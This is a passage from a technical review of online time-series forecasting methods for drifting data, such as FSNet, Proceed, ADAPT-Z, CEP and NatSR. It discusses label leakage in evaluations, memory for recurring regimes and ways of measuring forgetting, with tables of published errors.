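FSNet beats gradient descent in 10 of the 15 settings. Its error is much lower only on ETTm1 (by 25% at 24 steps and 12% at 96) and much higher only on ECL (by 15% at 48 steps and 14% at 96). In ten of the other settings, the two methods' errors differ by less than 5%.

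FSNet's higher squared error on ECL comes from a small number of very large errors, since its mean absolute error is slightly lower than gradient descent's at all three horizons. In the original results at 48 steps, FSNet's advantage came from avoiding such errors. On a dataset as badly scaled as ECL, squared error is a poor guide to which method is usually better.

The choice of backbone matters more than FSNet's adaptation. A PatchTST with no memory and no updates has lower squared and absolute errors than FSNet in all 15 settings. On ETTm1 at 24 steps, updating PatchTST with plain gradient descent lowers its error from 0.549 to 0.455, compared with 0.763 for FSNet. FSNet's adapter may still be useful, since Li and colleagues did not attach it to PatchTST.

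Updating the model still reduces error without leakage, at least with tuned learning rates. Li and colleagues tested gradient descent on three backbones, the TCN, PatchTST and iTransformer. It lowered the squared error relative to the frozen model in 42 of 45 settings. The three exceptions were all with the TCN on ETTh2, where a frozen TCN also beat FSNet at 48 and 96 steps. For PatchTST, the improvement ranged from about 0.5% on Traffic to 27% on ETTh2.

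DSOF did less well in these tests than in its original paper, and careful tuning of the gradient descent baseline is a likely reason. DSOF beat that baseline in most settings on the TCN, but in only 2 of 30 on the two transformers.

Retrieving similar past samples also gave mixed results. SOLID++, a version of SOLID that also fine-tunes the model throughout the stream, had a lower squared error than gradient descent in 14 of 15 settings on the TCN, but in only 5 on PatchTST. Old samples may be less useful to a backbone that already forecasts well under the conditions they came from.

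### What remains of the original claim

Pham and colleagues argued that a forecaster has to handle both new and recurring patterns, and presented FSNet as a way to do so. The leak-free results support the narrower claim that FSNet's additions to a convolutional network often reduce its error a little, and do so considerably on ETTm1. The large gains at 24 and 48 steps in the original paper do not reliably predict performance in live use.

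The evidence for FSNet's memory is weaker still. In the original ablation, the memory's clearest benefit on real data was on ETTh2 at 48 steps, but that result involved leakage. The delayed comparisons did not include a version of FSNet without its memory, so FSNet's gains on ETTm1 could come entirely from the adapter.

Scores from different papers are not comparable, even when the method, dataset and horizon are the same. The table lists five published forecast errors for FSNet on ETTh2 at 48 steps.

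| Source | When the model trains | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Every step, on answers not yet observed | 0.846 |
| *OneNet* | Once every 48 steps | 11.907 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Once every 48 steps | 12.624 |
| Lau and colleagues | Every step, on answers 48 steps old | 5.359 |
| Li and colleagues | Every step, on answers 48 steps old | 4.247 |

Leakage accounts for only part of this range. The papers also differ in how they divide the series, how long the look-back window is, and how they choose learning rates. The division matters because errors are usually scaled by the standard deviation of the early part of the series. If that standard deviation is 20% lower in one paper than in another, the same forecasts get a mean squared error 56% higher. The ranking of methods can change too. OneNet had a far lower average error than FSNet in the OneNet paper's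 own delayed test, but Li and colleagues found FSNet better than OneNet on the TCN in 11 of 15 settings.

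## Adapting before the answers arrive

With a 24-step horizon, the newest training sample whose outcomes are all known is 24 steps old, but the newest inputs are available immediately. Zhao and Shen's method, Proceed, uses these inputs to estimate how conditions have changed since that sample, then adjusts the model before forecasting. This is called proactive adaptation.

To measure the effect of delay, Zhao and Shen trained FSNet, OneNet and PatchTST either on the sample from $H$ steps earlier or, with leakage, on the sample from the previous step. The mean squared error was 107% higher on average with delayed answers, which they attribute to drift during the delay. However, leakage lowers the error even without drift, as it did for the random walk in the previous section, so drift explains only part of the gap. For PatchTST on ECL, the gap was 1% to 3%, so an early adjustment could gain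 little.

### Proceed, step by step

At each time step, Proceed does the following:

1. It trains the backbone with one gradient step on the newest complete sample, $(x_{t-H},y_{t-H})$.
2. A small network encodes that sample as a vector $c_{t-H}$, and a second one encodes the current look-back window as $c_t$. Both encode each variable separately and average the results. The drift estimate is $\delta_t=c_t-c_{t-H}$.
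3. A generator turns $\delta_t$ into scaling factors for the weights of each layer.
4. The backbone forecasts with the scaled weights, and Proceed then restores the unscaled ones.

For a layer with weights $\theta_{ij}$, the scaling is

$$[\alpha;\beta]=1+W_2^\top\sigma(W_1^\top\delta_t+b),\qquad \hat\theta_{ij}=\alpha_i\,\beta_j\,\theta_{ij},$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The scaling is low-rank because the factors $\alpha_i\beta_j$ form a matrix of rank one. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights but needs only 1,024 coefficients. $W_2$ starts at zero, so every factor starts at 1.

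The two encodings summarise almost the same data. The answered sample covers the last $L+H$ values, and the current window covers the last $L$ of them. For PatchTST with $L=512$ and $H=24$, they share 512 of 536 values. The drift estimate therefore contains no information beyond those 536 values, but Proceed uses it to change the forecaster's weights. This could let a linear forecaster use a different coefficient in each regime, which it can't do without Proceed.

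### Practising on shuffled history

The generator must learn how to change the weights in response to changes in the data. Zhao and Shen train it on the historical data in random order. For each batch, they estimate the drift between the average encoding of the previous batch and the encoding of each current sample, adjust the weights accordingly, and forecast. They use the forecast error to train the backbone, encoders and generator together. Because consecutive batches mix dates that are far apart, the generator is trained on many artificial drifts.

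Zhao and Shen expect new conditions to appear during the stream more often than new changes between conditions. Their method works only if training finds an encoding in which equal differences call for equal scaling. Suppose a forecaster has one coefficient and the encoders recover the coefficient itself. A rise from 0.1 to 0.3 requires a scaling factor of 3, while a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 requires about 1.33. The drift estimate is 0.2 in both cases, so the generator can't produce both factors. It could if the encoders recovered the coefficient's logarithm, because the difference between two logarithms determines the ratio of the coefficients.

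The experiments give some support for using differences. When Zhao and Shen gave the generator only the current encoding $c_t$, the average error rose by 6.5% on PatchTST but by only 1.2% on iTransformer. On PatchTST this version did slightly worse than gradient descent with no adjustment.

### What Proceed gained

Zhao and Shen tested Proceed without leakage on five datasets, three horizons and three backbones. It had or tied for the lowest mean squared error in 44 of the 45 settings. The table shows average reductions in mean squared error, calculated from the published scores.

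| Backbone | Compared with the frozen model | Compared with gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| TCN | 53% | 19% |
| PatchTST | 12% | 5% |
| iTransformer | 15% | 7% |

The second column is the better measure of the early adjustment, because Proceed also trains its backbone by gradient descent. All the models already normalised each look-back window by its own mean and standard deviation, so adjusting to simple changes in level or scale probably accounts for little of the gain. The TCN with Proceed beat a frozen PatchTST in 6 of 15 settings, and FSNet beat it in none.

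On the two transformers, Proceed's relative gain over gradient descent was larger at 24 steps than at 96 in nine of ten cases. For PatchTST on ETTh2, it fell from 17% to 4%. One might expect the gain to grow with the horizon if Proceed mainly corrects for drift during the delay. The observed decline is probably because the estimate describes conditions at the time of the forecast, which matter less for values 96 steps later.

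On the TCN, the gain was larger at 96 steps on three of the five datasets, but this may be because Proceed's encoders read more history than the TCN does. At that horizon they read 156 values, while the TCN's window has 60. Testing a TCN with a longer window would show how much of the gain came from the additional history.

Zhao and Shen also tried training on partial answers as they arrived. On ETTm1 at 24 steps, the error of PatchTST with gradient descent stayed at 0.455, and Proceed's fell only from 0.424 to 0.420. Each update also took up to $H$ times as much computation.

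### What the reset protects

Proceed discards its scaling factors after each forecast, so a bad adjustment has no direct effect on later forecasts. The encoders and generator stay frozen during the stream, so new data can't overwrite what they learned about drift. But the backbone keeps training, so it can still forget an old regime.

When that regime returns, Proceed can still forecast well if the generator produces the right correction for the current weights. But the generator learned its corrections for earlier weights, so they may no longer fit. FSNet's stored coefficients have the same weakness.

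Zhao and Shen mention a different kind of forgetting in an appendix. Joint training optimizes only the combined forecast of the backbone and adapter, so the backbone alone "could forget some predictive skills" that the adapter supplies. For this reason, Proceed also adjusts the weights when it computes the training forecast in step 1.

The adjustment can also end too soon. The drift estimate compares two stretches of data and assumes that the backbone has already learned the newest answered sample. Suppose the coefficient jumps from 0.9 to 0.1, with $L=60$ and $H=24$. After 84 steps, both encoders receive only values from the new regime, so the estimated drift returns to its usual level. By then, a backbone with a step size of 0.01 has trained on 61 samples from the new regime and closed 46% of the gap, which leaves its coefficient at about 0.53.

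Even if the adjustment was perfect until then, the remaining relearning adds about 9 to the total squared error, compared with 47 for the delayed learner in the previous section, which made no adjustment. If the change could be detected immediately from the window, Proceed could therefore avoid most of the relearning error in this example without storing the old regime. Zhao and Shen measured error only over the whole stream, so their results don't show how it develops after a change.

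### ADAPT-Z corrects features

Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) introduced ADAPT-Z in *Online Time Series Prediction Using Feature Adjustment*, presented at ICLR 2026. The method adjusts the network's internal features and makes only small updates to its weights. They argue that drift often comes from hidden factors, such as the state of the economy in a traffic forecast, and that a network's features are closer to those factors than its weights are.

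They split the forecaster into an encoder, which turns the window into features $z_t$, and a prediction head $g$. A small adapter $A$ computes a correction,

$$\hat y_t=g(z_t+\delta_t),\qquad \delta_t=A(z_t,\,G_{t-H}),$$

where $G_{t-H}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, computed from a batch of 24 answered samples. As answers arrive, gradient descent updates the adapter and, ten times more slowly, the last layer of the head.

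Suppose the only feature is the latest value $x$, the head multiplies it by 0.1, and the true coefficient is now 0.9. The right correction is $8x$, because $0.1(x+8x)=0.9x$. In the old regime the same $x$ needed no correction, so the adapter needs evidence of the regime as well as the feature. The gradient may not provide that evidence, because if values above and below zero are equally common, their feature gradients cancel in a batch average. An averaged gradient is better at showing when forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

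In tests, the current features helped ADAPT-Z more than the delayed gradients did. With SOFTS, one of three base forecasters, removing the gradients raised the error by an average of 0.6% over 13 datasets, while removing the features raised it by 2.1%.

ADAPT-Z reduced the error of the unadapted models by 1.0% (on exchange rates) to 12.6% (on solar power) across all three base forecasters and horizons of 1, 24 and 48 steps. These models had trained on 60% of each series, compared with 20% in the tests of Proceed, so they probably had less left to learn during the stream.

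Huang and colleagues also tested a version with no updates during the stream. They trained the adapter and fine-tuned the base forecaster, iTransformer, for three epochs on the training set, then froze both. The adapter still received recent gradients as an input. This version reduced error relative to the original iTransformer on all 13 datasets, by about 7% on average, and continued updates increased the reduction to about 10%. A frozen network can't forget, so this suggests that a forecaster can get much of the benefit of adaptation without that risk. However, they didn't test an iTransformer with the same additional training but no adapter, so some of the 7% may come from that training.

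ADAPT-Z also did better than Proceed on every dataset, but the test put Proceed at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues calibrated Proceed only on the validation data, to match ADAPT-Z's main setup. This gave Proceed a seventh of the data it could normally use to train on shuffled drifts.

### Unmix Drift compares before it pools

Proceed averages the encodings of all variables before comparing past and present. If one variable's encoding rises by 1 and another's falls by 1, the average does not change. Unmix Drift, the method of Li and colleagues, compares past and present before any averaging.

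The method maps the variables to $K$ learned components and converts their responses into shares that add up to 1. It subtracts each component's old share from its new one, then takes a weighted sum of the differences, giving more weight to components whose responses changed more before conversion. The result controls low-rank scaling factors like Proceed's.

Li and colleagues used two components ($K=2$). If the shares change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3, the differences are 0.2 and −0.2. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a drift signal of 0.12, but equal weights give zero. Equal weights always cancel the signal when there are only two components, so Li and colleagues' test with equal weights shows how the method performs with almost no information about drift. The table gives mean squared errors averaged over horizons of 24, 48 and 96.

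| Dataset | iTransformer: gradient descent | Equal weights | Full Unmix Drift | PatchTST: gradient descent | Equal weights | Full Unmix Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 4.506 | 4.342 | 4.180 | 3.765 | 4.466 | 3.746 |
| ETTm1 | 0.590 | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.576 | 0.589 | 0.552 |
| Weather | 1.140 | 1.023 | 1.005 | 0.992 | 1.068 | 0.984 |
| ECL | 4.965 | 4.806 | 4.691 | 4.899 | 4.863 | 4.680 |
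| Traffic | 0.368 | 0.353 | 0.347 | 0.385 | 0.356 | 0.349 |

On iTransformer, the version with equal weights achieved at least half of the improvement over gradient descent. That part can't come from estimating drift, and may come from the extra parameters or training. On PatchTST, equal weights did worse than gradient descent on three datasets, so the drift signal mattered more there.

In the main results, Unmix Drift had a lower mean squared error than Proceed in 44 of 45 settings, by 2.7% on average. Its training procedure may explain this better than its use of components. After the initial training, Unmix Drift refines its modules one after another on the validation stream. When Li and colleagues trained all the modules together instead, its average error was higher than Proceed's in at least seven of ten combinations of dataset and backbone. They did not try staged training with Proceed.

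Proceed and Unmix Drift take 1.6 to 2.6 times as long per step as gradient descent. For iTransformer on the Traffic dataset, a step took 21 milliseconds with gradient descent, 54 with Proceed and 53 with Unmix Drift.

### Conflicting scores for Proceed

The comparison also depends on which scores for Proceed are right. With the TCN on Traffic, Li and colleagues list the same mean squared errors for Proceed and DSOF at all three horizons (0.420, 0.460 and 0.574). The absolute errors differ in places, so some of the squared errors are probably copying mistakes. The largest improvement they report, 12.0%, comes from comparing Unmix Drift's 0.505 with the 0.574. Zhao and Shen reported 0.511 for Proceed in that setting, which would reduce the improvement to 1.2%.

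The errors that Li and colleagues report for the frozen models, gradient descent, FSNet, OneNet and SOLID++ match those of Zhao and Shen to three decimal places, so the two papers are not independent evidence about FSNet. Only Proceed's errors differ, and they are higher than Zhao and Shen's in 31 of 45 settings. Compared with Zhao and Shen's original results for Proceed, Unmix Drift has a lower error in 28 settings, but its error is 1.1% higher on average. That average depends heavily on the TCN on Weather, where Unmix Drift's errors are 15% to 26% higher. In the other settings, the two methods are about equal.

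Adjusting early can also make forecasts worse. For PatchTST on ETTh2 at 96 steps, Li and colleagues report an error of 6.828 for Proceed, compared with 6.178 for the frozen model, 6.032 for Unmix Drift and 5.770 for gradient descent. The error originally reported for Proceed was 5.555, lower than all of these, so its performance in this setting seems sensitive to implementation details.

None of the three papers reports a persistence or seasonal-naive forecast. The omission matters most for Traffic and ECL, where daily and weekly cycles make a seasonal-naive forecast a natural baseline.

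### Changes the window cannot show

*Online Time Series Forecasting with Theoretical Guarantees* proves that giving a forecaster the hidden variables behind a drift lowers the best attainable error, and that the benefit grows as the variables become easier to identify. Proactive methods have to identify these variables from inputs.

Inputs can't always reveal a change in their relation to the targets. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Ma and Michailidis, 2026) starts from a bound on error after a shift, with one term for changed inputs and another for a changed relation. A forecaster can estimate the first term immediately, but the second is "not estimable without target labels". Time series are a partial exception because recent targets soon enter the look-back window, though this helps only if the window contains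 the values that reveal the change.

Suppose each value depends on the one 60 steps earlier:

$$s_{t+1}=\varphi\,s_{t-59}+0.6\,\varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where $\varphi$ is 0.8 in one regime and −0.8 in the other, and $\varepsilon$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. A window of 60 values includes $s_{t-59}$, so a forecaster that knows the regime can predict the next value fairly well. But once either regime has settled, values fewer than 60 steps apart are independent and have variance 1. The window looks like pure noise in both regimes and contains no evidence about the sign of $\varphi$.

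| One-step forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Correct coefficient | 0.36 |
| Always zero | 1.00 |
| Coefficient from the other regime | 2.92 |

If the two regimes are equally likely, the best forecast from the window alone is zero. An encoder that takes only the current window as input cannot improve on that, however much drift it was trained on.

Pairs of values 60 steps apart show which regime the series is in. Proceed's encoding of the last sample whose true values are known can include such pairs, but after a switch, the first pair that reflects the new regime is complete only when a new value arrives. Feedback from past forecasts is then more useful than the current window. A model that stores both coefficients and compares their errors on the latest values would usually identify the new regime within a few steps.

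## Memory for recurring regimes, and direct tests of forgetting

Training a single set of weights on a new regime can erase what it learned from an old one, so some methods separately store whole forecasters, frozen parts of a network, or past samples. These methods often lowered error in their designers' tests, but few of those tests show that the improvement came from remembering old regimes.

### A pool of forecasters

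Zhan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Evolution Pool*, introduced CEP, which keeps several forecasters and selects one for each forecast. It works on one variable at a time and does not need to know when regimes change. Each forecaster has a "gene", a mean and standard deviation that summarise the data it has handled, with most of the weight on recent data. CEP works as follows:

1. It computes the mean and standard deviation of the latest values in the look-back window.
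2. It selects the forecaster with the nearest gene.
3. If the window's mean differs from that gene's mean by more than three of the gene's standard deviations, CEP copies the forecaster and assigns the copy to the new conditions. A forecaster must make a minimum number of forecasts before CEP can copy it.
4. The selected forecaster makes the forecast, and only that forecaster trains on the answer.
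5. CEP deletes a forecaster when its idle time exceeds 1.5 times the number of forecasts it has made.

Selection uses only the inputs, so it does not have to wait for the delayed true values. In training, CEP moves forward $H$ steps at a time, which avoids leakage but makes updates rare, as in the first delayed tests of FSNet.

CEP's rule for creating new forecasters detects only large changes in level. A 10.6% fall, like the one in French electricity demand in the winter of 2022–2023, would trigger it only if the gene's standard deviation were below about 3.5% of the mean. Electricity demand usually varies more than that within a day. CEP would also keep a single forecaster on S-Abrupt, the synthetic stream from FSNet's tests, because all three regimes in that stream have a mean of zero.

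The deletion rule limits how long CEP keeps a past regime's forecaster. If three regimes of equal length repeat in order, CEP deletes the first regime's forecaster halfway through the third, shortly before the first regime returns. Zhan and colleagues recommend a higher deletion threshold for yearly patterns.

### What the pool gained

Zhan and colleagues tested CEP on eight datasets with a look-back window of 60 steps. The table gives mean squared errors at a horizon of 60. Every column uses a temporal convolutional network (TCN) except the last, which uses SegRNN, a small recurrent network updated online without CEP.

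| Dataset | Plain TCN | TCN with CEP | Replay | FSNet | Plain SegRNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECL | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.685 | 0.822 | 0.314 |
| ETTh1 | 0.555 | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.547 | 0.356 |
| ETTh2 | 3.838 | 3.443 | 4.035 | 5.025 | 3.391 |
| ETTm1 | 1.201 | 0.964 | 1.862 | 2.013 | 0.883 |
| ETTm2 | 0.320 | 0.309 | 0.399 | 0.419 | 0.263 |
| Exchange | 0.694 | 0.553 | 3.550 | 3.879 | 0.397 |
| Traffic | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.862 | 1.314 | 0.930 |
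| WTH | 0.439 | 0.450 | 0.592 | 0.846 | 0.384 |

CEP lowered the TCN's error on six of the eight datasets, by 3% to 20%. SegRNN without CEP beat the TCN with CEP on seven of the eight. CEP usually helped stronger networks less. At the same horizon, it lowered iTransformer's error by at most 5% on any dataset.

The poor results for replay are hard to explain by forgetting. On the Exchange dataset of currency exchange rates, replay had five times the error of the plain TCN. DER++ also did worse than the plain TCN on six datasets. Yet in the delayed tests by Zhang and colleagues, which also updated models once per horizon, DER++ had beaten a plain network on five of six datasets. Unsuitable training settings are a more likely cause than anything inherent in replay.

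The "naive" models in these tests are ordinary networks that update online, and no persistence forecast is included. The lack of a persistence forecast matters most on Exchange, where CEP's relative gain was largest, because exchange rates behave much like a random walk. The comparison does include frozen pretrained models, and one of them, TimesFM 2.5, had a lower average error than the TCN with CEP on five of the eight datasets.

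The evidence that CEP benefits from remembering old regimes is weak. Averaged over the datasets and horizons of 30 and 60, the TCN's error was 0.844 without CEP and 0.762 with it. When Zhan and colleagues turned off deletion, so that CEP kept every forecaster, the average error was no lower, at 0.765, and the error on ECL rose from 0.314 to 0.335. Judging by the reported model sizes, the pool usually held only one or two forecasters, and never more than three. Some of CEP's gain may come from keeping unusual periods out of the main forecaster's training.

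Zhan and colleagues show one apparent return of an old regime, in a stretch of ETTm1. The plain network's error rose sharply there, while CEP switched to a stored forecaster and its error stayed low. They give only this example and don't report an average over many returns.

At a one-step horizon, a form of replay performed best on four datasets and a plain online network performed best on the other four. Zhan and colleagues conclude that gradual drift at short horizons does not require elaborate methods.

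### NatSR: bounded steps and replay

NatSR, by Urettini and colleagues, keeps one network and changes how it trains. It doesn't need to know regime boundaries. Its first component is the natural gradient,

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta\,\mathcal I_t^{-1}\nabla_w\log p(y_t\mid w_t),$$

where $\mathcal I_t$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predicted distribution responds to each change in the weights. In the one-weight forecaster, an ordinary gradient step changes the forecast by $\eta x^2e$, so the effect depends on the size of the input. A natural-gradient step changes it by $\eta e$, the same share of the error for any input.

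Urettini and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this step moves the weights closer on average to the best weights for the current data. They call this result information-theoretic optimality. It supports using natural gradients to track drift, but it doesn't show whether the network remembers old regimes.

The second component is a loss based on Student's t distribution, introduced earlier with score-driven models. For $m$ outputs, $\nu$ degrees of freedom and a regularisation constant $\tau$, the length of the step before multiplying by the learning rate is at most

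$$\frac14\sqrt{\frac{(\nu+1)(\nu+3)\,m}{\tau\nu}}.$$

This bound does not depend on the error, so even an extreme faulty reading has a limited effect. However, $\tau$ needs careful tuning. When Urettini and colleagues set the regularisation strength to 0.01 instead of the tuned value of 0.14, training failed on all three datasets they tried.

To avoid adapting too slowly after an abrupt drift, NatSR tracks the typical size of its errors with a scale $s$, which grows when large errors persist:

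$$s^2\leftarrow s^2+\alpha_s\frac{s^2\nu\,(e^2-s^2)}{s^2\nu+e^2},\qquad \alpha_s=0.1.$$

A larger scale lowers $\tau$ and so raises the bound. If $s^2$ rises from 1 to 4, the largest possible step grows by about 64%.

The last component is a buffer of 500 past samples, filled by reservoir sampling. At each step, the network trains on the new sample and eight from the buffer. With loss gradients $g$ and Fisher matrices $\mathcal I$ for the new samples ($N$) and the buffer samples ($B$), the change in the weights is proportional to

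$$-(\mathcal I_N+\lambda\mathcal I_B+\tau I)^{-1}(g_N+\lambda g_B),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the past and $I$ is the identity matrix. The buffer's gradient pulls the network towards its old answers, and the buffer's Fisher matrix shrinks steps that would strongly change forecasts for the stored samples. This second effect resembles EWC but needs no task boundaries.

The buffer also makes the scale respond more slowly to drift, because the algorithm averages the scale update over all nine samples. Suppose typical errors are 1 and the errors on new samples jump to 3. With $\nu=50$, $s^2$ would approach 9 without the buffer, but with it $s^2$ would level off near 1.8 if errors on the replayed samples stayed at 1.

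### NatSR's results one step ahead

Urettini and colleagues report that NatSR had the lowest mean absolute scaled error (MASE) on five of seven datasets. They followed FSNet's procedure and say the only difference was how they tuned the online learning rate. Their results at horizons of 24 and 48 therefore come from models trained on target values that would not yet have been observed in real use.

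The one-step results don't have this problem. The table gives the MASE for each method. "NatSR fast" has $\nu=500$ instead of 50 and uses the AdamW optimiser.

| Dataset | Plain | Replay | DER++ | FSNet | OneNet | NatSR | NatSR fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| ETTh2 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| ETTm1 | 1.18 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
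| ETTm2 | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| WTH | 1.47 | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.25 |
| ECL | 1.67 | 1.43 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 3.53 | 0.78 |
| Traffic | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

NatSR still did best on the same five datasets, but its lead over the best other method was only 2% to 5%, compared with 6% to 17% at 24 steps.

MASE compares a model's error with that of persistence, so these scores also include the baseline that most earlier comparisons lack. If the persistence error was computed on the same stream, no method in the table beat persistence on ETTh2, ETTm2 or WTH.

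Plain replay lowered the error of the online network on all seven datasets, by 4% to 14%. Urettini and colleagues tested the effect of replay in NatSR at 24 steps only. Removing the buffer raised the error by 13% on ETTh1, 11% on ETTm1 and 8% on WTH, while removing the changing scale raised it by 5% to 6%. Leakage affects all these figures.

Even the one-step gain from replay may not come from remembering old regimes. A network with a buffer trains on nine samples per step instead of one, which makes its gradients less noisy. Comparing a buffer of recent samples with an equally large buffer of older ones could test this. In the tests by Lau and colleagues, a short recent buffer was enough.

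On ECL, NatSR's error was more than five times that of OneNet. Urettini and colleagues explain that ECL and Traffic have large, sudden and persistent regime changes, where memory and stability are "not rewarded". However, their results suggest that small update steps were the main problem, because the fast version of NatSR kept the replay buffer but lowered the error on ECL from 3.53 to 0.78.

NatSR is also slow. Its online phase on ETTh1 at 24 steps took 588 seconds, compared with 124 for replay and 71 for plain gradient descent.

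### cPNN: a new column for each regime

A network can avoid overwriting old weights by freezing them. In cPNN, by Giannini, Ziffer and Della Valle (2023), in *cPNN*, the network starts as a single recurrent module called a column. At each change of regime, cPNN freezes the current column and adds a new one. The new column receives the input $X_i$ together with the internal features of the previous column:

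$$h_i^{(k)}=\mathrm{LSTM}\big([X_i,\;h_i^{(k-1)}]\big),$$

where $h_i^{(k)}$ is the output of column $k$ for item $i$ in the sequence, and LSTM is a standard recurrent layer. The new column can therefore reuse old knowledge without changing it.

The method assumes that drifts are abrupt and that their timing is known. Giannini and colleagues tested it on classification, using synthetic streams in which a point moves randomly in a square and the network predicts which side of a curve the point is on. Each regime lasted 50,000 data points, or about 390 batches.

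The experiments compared cPNN with a single network that kept training and with a new network for each regime. In the simplest test, the labels swapped once, and the table gives the accuracy after the swap.

| Curve and period | One network | New network | cPNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler curve, first 50 batches | 87.2% | 90.3% | 96.0% |
| Simpler curve, after batch 100 | 98.0% | 97.5% | 98.9% |
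| More complex curve, first 50 batches | 74.2% | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| More complex curve, after batch 100 | 88.3% | 83.4% | 92.7% |

At first, the network that kept training did slightly worse than a new one because it had learned the opposite labels. cPNN had an easier task because its frozen column had already learned the curve, so the new column mainly had to learn to reverse the labels.

In longer tests with four regimes, cPNN usually did better early in each regime, but the single network often caught up after 100 batches and sometimes overtook it. On one stream, the single network's accuracy late in the second regime was 89.7%, compared with 87.7% for cPNN.

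These results show that stored knowledge can speed up learning of a related new regime. But no regime returned, and Giannini and colleagues did not retest the old ones, so the results don't show how cPNN handles recurrence. A frozen column can't forget, but the system must recognise when that column's regime returns and select the column to benefit from it. As designed, cPNN would add another column instead, so the network would grow with every change. Giannini and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checking whether a regime has appeared before.

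### Replay with a protected past

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* divides the replay buffer into two tiers. The permanent tier holds a representative 10% of the samples from an initial base period, chosen by clustering. The recent tier holds the last 300 samples, or 12.5 days of hourly data. Each replayed sample has an 80% chance of coming from the permanent tier.

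The data are hourly measurements from 12 air-quality stations in Beijing. The base period runs from March 2013 to March 2014, and the stream continues to February 2017. The stations use federated learning to share a network without pooling their data. Each station trains the network on its own data, and a server averages the resulting weights. The network forecasts temperature, fine particulate matter (PM2.5) or wind speed 6, 12 or 24 hours ahead.

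The network receives no signal when regimes change. All 12 stations update if the error at any one of them exceeds a threshold in two consecutive forecast windows. If errors are Gaussian, the threshold is about one standard deviation above the median error, so about 16% of errors would exceed it even without drift. If errors were also independent across windows and stations, at least one station would meet the condition at about 26% of steps, so many updates may have little to do with drift.

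The test measures retention directly. It defines forgetting as the root-mean-square error on the base period after the stream minus the error before it, and adds the result to the error on the stream:

$$\mathrm{SP}=\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{stream}}+\left(\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{base}}^{\text{after}}-\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{base}}^{\text{before}}\right).$$

Lower scores are better. The table gives the scores at 6 hours and the average over all nine combinations of target and horizon.

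| Method | Temperature | PM2.5 | Wind speed | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.2413 | 0.1582 | 0.1504 | 0.1880 |
| Fine-tuning on recent samples | 0.2139 | 0.1614 | 0.1767 | 0.1886 |
| EWC | 0.2043 | 0.1532 | 0.1512 | 0.1799 |
| Single replay buffer | 0.1966 | 0.1502 | 0.1577 | 0.1760 |
| Two-tier replay | 0.1827 | 0.1083 | 0.1316 | 0.1559 |

Two-tier replay had the best (lowest) score in all nine cases, averaging 11.4% lower than a single replay buffer. Fine-tuning did no better than the frozen model on average, because its losses on wind speed offset its gains on temperature.

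Because the score adds two quantities, it doesn't show whether two-tier replay forecast the stream better. A score of 0.156 could come from a stream error of 0.156 with no forgetting, or from a stream error of 0.190, worse than the frozen model's, and a drop of 0.034 in the error on the base period.

Such a fall is possible because the updates keep training on base-period samples, at ten times the original learning rate. Forgetting is measured partly on those same samples, which gives replay methods an advantage. A fairer test would keep some of the base period out of both training and replay.

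The design also assumes that the base period contains the regimes worth remembering. A regime that first appears during the stream enters only the recent tier, which loses it after 12.5 days.

### Three measures of retention

Researchers can measure retention in at least three ways. Average forgetting, defined in the first section, is the rise in error on old regimes after later training. It suits experiments with known tasks, such as fine-tuning a pretrained forecaster on one dataset after another. When the scores are errors, backward transfer is average forgetting with the opposite sign, so a positive value means that later training improved performance on old regimes.

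The third measure compares the model's error in the first steps after a regime returns with its error in the first steps when that regime originally appeared. Lower error on the return suggests that the model kept something useful, if it had a similar amount to learn both times and general training does not explain the improvement.

Suppose a coefficient alternates every 1,000 steps between 0.1 (regime A) and 0.9 (regime B), starting with B. The inputs are always $+1$ or $-1$, and the noise variance is 1. The table compares three forecasters:

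- A tracker updates one coefficient with a step size of 0.025.
- A fixed forecaster always uses 0.5.
- A tracker with memory stores each regime's coefficient. When a regime returns, it uses the wrong coefficient for 14 steps before switching.

| Mean squared error | Tracker | Fixed at 0.5 | Tracker with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A, just after training on A | 1.01 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| On A, after training on B | 1.65 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
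| Backward transfer | −0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| First 50 steps of A, first appearance | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| First 50 steps of A, on its return | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| Live average, once both regimes have appeared | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.01 |

The tracker has by far the highest average forgetting of the three. Its error on A rises by 0.64 after it trains on B, and it relearns A no faster the second time. Yet relearning adds only about 0.013 per step to its live error, because the relearning period is a small part of each regime. The fixed forecaster forgets nothing but has the highest live error.

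The same amount of forgetting can add much more error in a larger model. In the earlier example with 100 coefficients, even the best tracker had an excess error of about 0.25 per step.

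## Frozen and pretrained forecasters with small online correctors

Most of the methods described so far either keep training the main forecaster or store copies of it. A simpler way to protect what the forecaster has learned is to stop training it and let a small corrector adjust its forecasts as new data arrive. This prevents forgetting in the main forecaster, but the corrector can still forget, and its adjustments may make the forecasts worse.

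### Forecasters pretrained on many series

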